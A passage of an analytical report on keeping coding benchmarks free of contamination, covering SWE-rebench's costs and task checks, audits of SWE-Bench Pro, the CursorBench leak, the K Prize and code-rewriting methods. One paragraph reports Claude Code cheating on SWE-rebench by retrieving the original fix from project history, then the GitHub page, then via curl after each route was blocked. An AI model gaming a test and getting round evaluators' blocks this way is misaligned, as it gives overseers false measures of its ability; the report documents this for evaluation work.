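The last row comes from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Factory*, who built an automatic pipeline for four programming languages.

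These yields have different starting points, so they don't show which method works best. SWE-bench's 90,000 pull requests include many with no linked issue, which SWE-rebench excluded before counting. SWE-rebench estimates that including them would make its own pool about eight times larger. If the same ratio holds for SWE-bench, about 11,000 of its pull requests had a linked issue, and its yield from those was about 20%.

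SWE-Factory's 40% covers only the last stage, setting up the software and validating the tests. The equivalent figure for SWE-rebench is 14% (21,336 of 153,400). But SWE-Factory used just 12 repositories and could reuse a working setup from one issue for others in the same project. SWE-rebench drew on more than 30,000 repositories, many of which probably had poor installation instructions.

The language models that do this work are cheap. SWE-Factory cost an average of $0.045 per task with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which produced 269 valid tasks, and $0.024 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced 225. At the higher price, processing all of SWE-rebench's 153,400 candidates would cost about $6,900, not counting the machines that run the tests. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that SWE-Gym, an earlier dataset, required over 200 hours of setting up environments by hand, and that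 Multi-SWE-bench took 68 expert annotators about a year.

Even a large collection of tasks contains few recent ones that are usable. Only 294 of SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks went into its first benchmark, or about 73 for each of the first four months of 2025. The others were too old or failed stricter rules, such as a limit of three changed files. Each task also needs a container image of one to ten gigabytes, so the 860 tasks that Andriushchenko lists for the leaderboard could take up several terabytes.

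### Checking tasks

Some unfair tests get past an automatic pipeline. Guo and colleagues compared their automatic validation with human judgment on 1,030 tasks. It accepted every task that people considered valid, but people judged 8% of the tasks it accepted to be invalid. In all of those, the tests could not start on the old code, typically because they called a function that the fix would add, so a model would have to guess its name.

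SWE-rebench's automatic quality labels miss many such problems. In the 413 validation examples mentioned earlier, the labelling model flagged only 42% of the 180 tasks that people had marked as having unfair tests, and 20% of the 84 they had marked as having unclear issues.

Removing every task with a bad fairness label would lower the share of tasks with unfair tests from 44% to about 34%. Removing tasks whose issues are labelled unclear would lower the share with unclear issues from 20% to 18%. These filters would discard some good tasks and leave most of the problem in place.

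The SWE-rebench team therefore also checks the final tasks by hand, which takes about one working day each month, or about eight minutes per task for a batch of 57. The team starts with about 10% more tasks than it needs because some faults become visible only after models have attempted the tasks.

A thorough check takes far longer. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The first method found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) and the second found 249 (34.1%), from which OpenAI estimated that about 30% are broken.

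The engineers' part alone required 1,430 reviews, which would take 715 hours at half an hour each. If the same share of SWE-rebench's 57 February tasks needed five half-hour reviews each, the team would spend about 55 hours a month on them instead of one day.

Some of the faults raise scores. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem the engineers found was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. These tasks may explain why another audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found fewer broken tasks. That audit covered the whole set, and 15% to 24% of the tasks were classed as unsolvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was weak testing, OpenAI's two figures would be about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

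OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so other evaluators can't simply remove the broken tasks. They have to repeat the audit or accept the faults.

The work continues after publication. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had public solutions, and two had become so easy that all the latest models solved them every time.

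### Running the models

SWE-rebench publishes what each model costs to run, at the model providers' prices. On the February 2026 tasks, the cost per problem ranged from $0.08 for two small models to $4.91 for Claude Code. Running all 34 models and agents with scores costs $23.62 per problem. The team runs each one five times, so a full round on 57 problems costs about $6,700 if the published figures are for one attempt, as the token counts suggest. Twelve rounds a year would cost about $81,000, not counting staff and machines.

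The setup affects the cost as much as the choice of model does. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per problem in the team's own simple agent. Claude Code, which also used Opus 4.6 as its main model, cost more than four times as much and scored seven points lower. Caching, which lets a provider charge less for text the model has already processed, can also cut the cost sharply. When SWE-rebench turned it on for Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025, the cost per problem fell from $5.29 to $0.91.

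Some of the spending is wasted on the one or two model runs that become invalid each month, often because of a fault at the provider or a change in a model's default settings. The team also has to read the agents' logs for cheating. Claude Code first found the original fix in the project's saved history, so the team deleted all history from after the issue. The agent then opened the GitHub page with its web tool. When the team blocked that tool, the agent downloaded the page with `curl`.

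A benchmark can also lose tasks when models cheat. Snorkel AI (2026) excludes a task from its default leaderboard if a leading model cheated on every attempt. This rule removed 12 of the 100 tasks in one version. With more attempts per model, the next version lost only five, but the update required tens of thousands of long runs, which the company says took considerable time and expense.

### Old models and new tasks

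Adding a new model to an existing window takes only one set of runs. Adding a new window costs more, because every model must be run on it before readers can compare them all on the same tasks. Older models' previous scores can't be used for this comparison because they come from different bugs.

SWE-rebench limits this cost by dropping models. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it added about 40 models, settings and agents to its leaderboard. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was added on 14 January and was gone on 20 March. In the February window, 63 of the leaderboard's 97 rows have no scores. Scoring them too would nearly triple the cost of that round, if those models cost about as much to run as the others.

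One of the empty rows belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, which had ranked first on the October 2025 tasks. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked first on the February tasks, but we can't tell from those results how much better it is than Opus 4.5. Google's Android team also drops models quickly. On 8 July it added Claude Opus 4.8 to its coding leaderboard and archived Claude Opus 4.6 (Android Developers, *Changelog*, 2026).

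An evaluator can resume testing a dropped model as long as its developer still offers it. Once the developer shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside the company can test it on new tasks, so outsiders have only its scores on old windows. Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, so they make better long-term reference points. But they are usually weaker than the best hosted models, and someone has to pay for the hardware to run them.

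### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a model can solve half of the bugs a benchmark might include. On a random 40 of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points. It could easily score 42% one month and 58% the next without having changed.

A comparison of two such models is even less precise if each attempts its own random sample of *n* tasks. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.5/*n*). For a 5-point difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, each model needs

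*n* = 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 770 tasks.

Even then, a real 5-point lead would reach the threshold only about half the time, because chance would often shrink the measured lead. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 tasks each.

Giving both models the same tasks reduces these numbers, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the difference. If those make up a share *D* of the total, the required number is approximately

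*n* = *D* × (1.96/0.05)².

Comparing the models takes about 300 tasks if they disagree on 20% of them, and about 150 if they disagree on 10%. This is a strong reason to rerun old models on the new tasks, despite the expense.

The next table assumes 50 new tasks a month, close to SWE-rebench's recent rate, and two models that each solve about half of them. The last two columns give the smallest difference between the models that would be statistically significant.

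| Window | Tasks | Standard error of one score | Different tasks for each model | Same tasks, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 7.1 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| 3 months | 150 | 4.1 points | 11 points | 7 points |
| 6 months | 300 | 2.9 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| 12 months | 600 | 2.0 points | 6 points | 4 points |

SWE-rebench's published margins are much smaller than these because they only reflect how much a score varies when the same tasks are run again. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leaderboard lists a score of 65.3% with a standard error of 0.66 points, based on five runs on the same 57 tasks. The standard error rises to about six points if it also includes the chance variation in which bugs programmers reported and fixed that month.

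The top ten places on that leaderboard span 5.3 points, or about three of the 57 tasks. The order may be right for those tasks, but it is weak evidence of which model is best at fixing bugs in general.

The team could get more precision from the same number of attempts by using more tasks. Five runs on each of 57 tasks make 285 attempts. One run on each of 285 tasks would cost about the same in model fees and reduce the standard error to about 2.8 points. But the team would no longer learn how reliably a model solves the same task. Checking the tasks, at eight minutes each, would also take five days instead of one, so the supply of checked tasks limits the team more than the money for running models does.

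### What a wider window gives up

The easiest way to get more tasks is to accept older ones, but these are more likely to be in a model's training data. According to AI-Radar, SWE-rebench moved in spring 2026 from monthly updates to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May. For a model that solves 60% of the tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points with 110 tasks, compared with 6.5 points with 57. But the leaderboard includes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced in April. The March tasks all predate it, so its result on the full batch is potentially contaminated under the project's own rule.

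Collecting enough new tasks to compare two models takes longer than most models hold the lead. In Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. At 50 tasks a month, an evaluator who uses only tasks that postdate a model's release needs six months to confirm a 5-point lead over a rival, even if both models attempt the same tasks. By then, a newer model will probably have overtaken both.

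Joining several short windows doesn't solve this, because scores from different windows aren't directly comparable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% on SWE-rebench's January 2026 tasks and 57.4% on the February ones. Kimi K2.5, from the same company, went from 37.9% to 58.5%. These higher scores aren't evidence that either model improved, because the February round had different bugs and different rules. The SWE-rebench team had removed its limit of 80 steps per attempt, stopped showing models a worked example, and begun to supply some of the function names the tests require.

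Evaluators can try to correct for such changes with a model that appears in both windows. If that reference model gained ten points, they can subtract ten from every score in the second window. But this assumes the change affected all models equally. Kimi K2 Thinking gained 13.6 points and Kimi K2.5 gained 20.6, so the choice between them would change the correction by seven points. Using several reference models would give a better estimate, but each would add to the cost of every round.

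### Promised and actual updates

Four well-known benchmarks promised regular new material, and their records differ widely.

LiveCodeBench has gone longest without new problems. As of 10 July 2026, its latest public release was version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru (2026). Developers and testers kept using it. Vals AI was still running it on new models in September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 90.52%. That model's training cutoff is more than a year after the newest problem, so the benchmark's distinctive filter, which selects problems published after a model's cutoff, would leave none to test it on. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had reached their ceiling. In October, LLM Reference, an index of benchmark results, recorded a version 6 score that the Chinese company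 Alibaba had reported for one of its Qwen models.

*LiveBench* covers coding, mathematics, reasoning and other subjects. Its builders planned to update questions monthly, and the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page says the whole set changes every six months. Replacing a sixth of the questions each month would fit both schedules, but some questions would then be almost six months old, about twice as long as a model usually stays in the lead. The paper's title originally described the benchmark as "contamination-free" and now describes it as "contamination-limited", which is more accurate.

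In early 2026, SWE-bench-Live still advertised monthly updates on its Hugging Face page, but by then it was updating its newer collections rather than the original Python tasks.

SWE-rebench has the best record of the four. Its team published results for every month from August 2025 to February 2026, and then for the larger spring batch.

| Benchmark | Planned updates | Newest tasks with known dates |
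|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | New problems over time | April 2025 |
| SWE-bench-Live, original Python tasks | Monthly | April 2025 |
| SWE-rebench | Monthly, then larger batches | May 2026 |

Even SWE-rebench's May tasks are too old for Claude Fable 5.1, so testing that model on post-cutoff tasks would take a summer batch.

### Who pays

Companies that sell AI products or services pay for much of this work. Microsoft researchers built SWE-bench-Live, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding assistant. Several *LiveBench* researchers work at universities, while others work at Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Abacus.AI, which sells AI software. OpenAI, which competes on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, paid for its own audits of both. Its evidence against the two benchmarks is detailed, but because it sells models, it has an interest in which tests its customers take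 seriously.

LiveCodeBench began mainly as a university project. Academic researchers usually get more credit for a new benchmark than for a third year of updates to an old one, which may be partly why the public releases stopped.

Nebius, which runs SWE-rebench, rents out computing power for AI. The leaderboard brings the company attention, and its coverage of models with downloadable weights helps customers who might run those models on Nebius' machines. This could bias which models the team tests, although a closed model from Anthropic came first in February.

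Nebius also gets training data from the same pipeline. Its second collection, SWE-rebench-V2, has about 32,100 tasks built from issues. The team says some leading AI companies used the first collection to train better models. Nebius therefore has a reason to keep collecting tasks even if the leaderboard earns nothing.

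## Do private, delayed or rewritten tests stay clean for longer?

Refreshing a benchmark takes a lot of work, partly because every task it publishes soon becomes possible training data. Builders can avoid some of that work by testing models on private code, collecting tasks only after teams have submitted their models, or rewriting old tasks so that a memorised answer is no longer correct.

### Code that outsiders can't see

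SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, has three parts. Anyone can download the public part, which has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps the held-out part private. It has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 private start-up codebases.

AI companies can't download the tasks in the held-out part, but the projects behind them are public, so a snapshot may contain the fixes. Scale AI tries to discourage training on these projects by choosing ones with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. These licences may deter some companies, but they don't show what a model was trained on. Only the commercial part keeps both the tasks and the fixes off the public web.

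Comparing the public, held-out and commercial parts could in principle separate two routes of contamination. A model trained on the published tasks should do better on the public part than on the held-out part, and one trained on snapshots of open-source projects should do better on the held-out part than on the commercial part. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 18% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 solved about 23% and 15%. Each difference has a standard error of a little under 3 points, so Claude Opus 4.1's 5-point gap could be chance, but GPT-5's 8-point gap probably isn't.

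Even a real gap could have other causes. Start-ups' code may rely on in-house conventions that make it harder to work with, and the share of faulty tasks may differ between the parts. OpenAI had access to the public tasks and estimated that about 30% of them are broken, but outsiders can't repeat that audit on the commercial tasks.

The launch gaps are also weak evidence about current models, which score far higher. In July 2026, Handy AI's *Model Drop* listed SWE-Bench Pro scores of 64.7% for Grok 4.5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.4% for Claude Fable 5, without specifying which part of the benchmark they came from. These scores are probably from the public part, so a reader would need each model's score on the commercial part to know whether it had improved as much on private code.

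### The CursorBench leak

Private code stays clean only while it stays out of training sets. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tests models on tasks from its own codebase. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record questions they asked a model and the pull requests they submitted as answers. The company cleans these up to make CursorBench and refreshes the set every two to three months.

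In July 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with Cursor. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI had also acquired Cursor. In a note to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but that the exact impact was unclear. Cursor left the benchmark out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

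Public bug fixes reach training data by the same route. If an engineer merged a pull request before the snapshot, the snapshot probably contains the answer to the corresponding task. For later tasks, it contains only the surrounding code, which could still help. A model that has seen the codebase has an advantage on CursorBench because the benchmark's task descriptions are deliberately short and vague, and the benchmark also assesses whether a solution follows the codebase's existing conventions.

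Cursor still lists Grok 4.5 in its table for CursorBench 3.2, with an asterisk. At its high setting, the model scored 66.7%, 4.4 points above the best result for Claude Opus 4.8, but on SWE-Bench Pro it scored 4.5 points below Opus 4.8. The leak may explain part of that reversal, but Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens from its users' work, which could have made it better at this kind of task without exposing any answers. Cursor could investigate by comparing the model's scores on tasks from before and after the snapshot, using other models as controls. Outsiders can't, because they don't have the tasks or their dates.

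Private benchmarks also need renewal, and their scores are no easier to compare over time. Cursor reports that Claude Opus 5's best score on its benchmark fell from 70.0% on version 3.2 to 46.6% on version 4.0, which added longer tasks. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 56.1% to 27.7%. Since models from several companies fell by similar amounts, harder tasks are a better explanation than the loss of leaked answers. Cursor then changed some problems and raised the time limit for version 4.1. Terminal-Bench's numbering system requires a new first number for changes like these, so that users know they have to rerun every model.

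Running a hosted model on private code also means sending the code to the model's developer and trusting them not to train on it.

### Tasks collected after the deadline

The K Prize doesn't need to keep its test secret because it creates the test after the models. Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski (2024) offered $1 million to the first system to solve more than 90% of a new set of SWE-bench-style tasks. Entrants had to use open code and models with downloadable weights.

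Round one of the K Prize closed on 12 March 2025 with 616 teams. The organisers started collecting GitHub issues for the test only after it closed (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). They accepted no new entries while they collected the issues.

Because of this order, the organisers didn't have to trust any stated cutoff. They already had the submitted systems, so no team could retrain its model, and a bug report written after 12 March couldn't have been in the training data. The systems also ran offline, so they couldn't look up fixes that developers had published before the test. However, the design doesn't protect against old code with a new date.

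Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the round and $50,000 with a score of 7.5%. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* misleadingly presents this as the result of "top AI models". The rules excluded closed models, and according to *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, the limited computing power favoured smaller models. This was partly intentional, since Konwinski told Semafor that the prize was meant to encourage "small AI".

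The best score on SWE-bench Verified around that time was about 75%, but the difference of more than 67 points doesn't measure contamination, because the models, computing limits and tasks all differed. Running the winning system on old SWE-bench tasks under the K Prize's limits would be a fairer comparison.

Konwinski wrote in March 2025 that the team was already working on the next phase, but no later round appears to have produced results. The first round took about four months from the deadline to the published score, which is longer than a model now usually stays in the lead.

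The design suits models with downloadable weights because the organisers can hold a copy. With a hosted model, they would have to trust the company not to change it between the deadline and the test. They would also have to connect to the company's servers, which would reveal the tasks and make it harder to rule out outside help. ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract reasoning puzzles, deals with this by keeping two hidden sets. Systems competing for the prize run on a private set without internet access, which excludes hosted models such as GPT and Claude. A separate leaderboard allows hosted models and uses a "semi-private" set.

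SWE-rebench's rule for unmarked results is the closest equivalent to the K Prize for a hosted model. It is a reasonable compromise as long as the company doesn't change the weights behind the version name.

### Rewriting familiar code

Rewriting can use existing bugs and public code. In *CODECLEANER*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that makes 11 kinds of change to Python code without altering what it does. For example, it replaces variable names with synonyms, swaps the two branches of an `if` statement and converts `for` loops into `while` loops. It can also add decorators, short labels above a function that wrap it in extra code, such as a timer.

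One of their examples is a function from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. At first, 41% of its text matched The Stack, the public code collection. Changing names such as `current_row` to `currentRow` cut the overlap to 21%, and swapping the branches of one `if` statement cut it to zero.

The researchers then applied the changes to 384 Python functions from The Stack. Together, the changes reduced the average overlap from 87% to 22%. For 324 classes (larger units that group several functions) from three popular libraries, the overlap fell from 66% to 32%. The changes had less effect on Java, where the best single change reduced the overlap only from 98% to 81%.

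These figures show that a search for matching text would miss the rewritten code, but not that the code would be unfamiliar to a model. The overlap counts only exact matches of 50 characters in a row. Changing every fiftieth character would reduce the overlap to zero and leave 98% of the text intact.

The researchers measured familiarity using the probabilities that four models gave to the least expected tokens in each function. Adding decorators and renaming variables made the code clearly less familiar to all four. Standardising the formatting made it slightly more familiar, perhaps because the models were trained on so much code in a standard format. The researchers didn't test whether the changes affected how many tasks the models solved.

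An earlier study by Cao and colleagues did. In the experiment on Python functions described above, they also rewrote the functions from 2021 and again had eight models complete the last statement. The table shows the score changes in percentage points. The number of functions is inferred from the published percentages.

| Change to the code | Functions tested | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Range | Average |
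|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting loops | 122 | 8 | 0 | +1.7 to +11.4 | +5.5 |
| Swapping `if` branches | 174 | 4 | 3 | −3.4 to +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Renaming variables | 275 | 4 | 3 | −1.4 to +3.7 | +0.4 |
| Adding unused parameters | 381 | 0 | 7 | −7.2 to 0 | −1.9 |
| Adding decorators | 384 | 0 | 8 | −15.9 to −1.9 | −7.6 |

The researchers conclude that changing the structure of code can improve a model's performance, but the gains from converting loops may come from the choice of functions. All eight loop scores match whole numbers of functions out of 122, and several are impossible with the full sample of 384. So the researchers seem to have compared scores on functions that contain a loop with scores on the full sample. Functions with loops may have more predictable last lines, such as `return result`. The CodeCleaner measurements also suggest that the gains come from the choice of functions,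 because converting loops made individual functions slightly less familiar to the models.

The results for decorators are more reliable because the sample appears to be the same 384 functions before and after the change. All eight models did worse. The change may have disrupted their memory of the functions, but the extra lines could also make code harder for a model that had never seen it. Researchers could test this by adding the same decorators to functions written after the models' cutoffs. If scores fell just as much, memory wouldn't be the explanation.

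Renaming can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In one function, the tool changed `encoded` to `ciphered`, which would also mislead a human programmer because the code converts a video file to text and doesn't encrypt anything.

A rewritten task that is just as hard as the original may still be a semantic duplicate. If so, it is contaminated if the original was in the training data. Rewriting can hide this contamination, as it did with GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, but can't remove it.

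### New bugs in old files

A more thorough approach is to put a different bug in the same code. *SWE-AT-SCALE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed 13,407 real bug fixes, many of them from sources such as SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, and used them to train a small model to turn correct code into broken code. A second version, SWE-at-Scale+, describes the bug in words, and another model then writes the buggy code. The researchers keep a bug only if it makes at least one of the project's tests fail, and a language model writes the issue.

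They used both versions to create new bugs in the files that SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from. Software engineers who compared the new bugs with real ones judged the new bug more likely to occur in practice in 56% of pairs for the first version and 61% for the second. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models solved. It includes tasks from LLM-Modify, an older method in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash was simply asked to insert bugs.

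| Source of the bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8 | 69.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| LLM-Modify | 79.9 | 35.8 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5 | 31.7 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2 | 16.8 | 35.3 | 37.0 |

The fall from over 90% to under 50% can't show how much the models relied on memory in SWE-bench Verified, because the method of making the artificial bugs also has a large effect on difficulty. DeepSeek's scores on the three sets of artificial bugs range from 33% to 80%, even though the sets are in the same files.

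The new tasks aren't clean either. To fix an artificial bug, a model only has to restore the original code. That code has been public for years, so a training snapshot may well contain the solution even though the issue is new. The low scores suggest that models often fail to use that knowledge, as some did with real fixes on SWE-bench Verified, but a later model might use it better. Builders could avoid this by putting artificial bugs in private code or in code written after a model's release.

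### Which failures each approach prevents

The table compares how well each approach deals with the three ways in which a post-cutoff benchmark can stop being clean.

| Approach | Newer training data | Wrong cutoff | Old code with a new date | How long it lasts | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual refresh | Protects while new tasks keep coming | Protects if tasks postdate the release | No protection | Until a model trains on later data | Low, since the tasks can be public |
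| Private code | Protects unless the code leaks | Protects, since the date doesn't matter | Partial, since private projects also copy public code | Until a leak or publication | High, since outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Delayed collection | Protects for the submitted copy | Protects | No protection | Indefinitely for that copy, but new models need a new round | Low for the tasks, but excludes most hosted models |
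| Rewriting | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unknown, and shorter if developers train on similar rewrites | Low, since the method and tasks can be public |

Delayed collection gives the strongest assurance about dates, but it requires a copy of the model and several months. Private code is more practical for a company choosing a coding assistant, because the company can test hosted models on its own past bug fixes and doesn't have to convince anyone else. For a public leaderboard, refreshing the tasks is still the best option, because outsiders can inspect them and their dates. Rewriting is a useful extra check, but it doesn't justify calling the tasks clean.

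None of these approaches fully prevents old code from entering a test under a new date, so benchmark builders still need to search for earlier copies of each solution, even for tasks from private projects.

Combining private code with a date rule would prevent the kind of leak that affected CursorBench. If Cursor had scored Grok 4.5 only on work its engineers did after the model's training ended, the leaked snapshot couldn't have contained the solutions.
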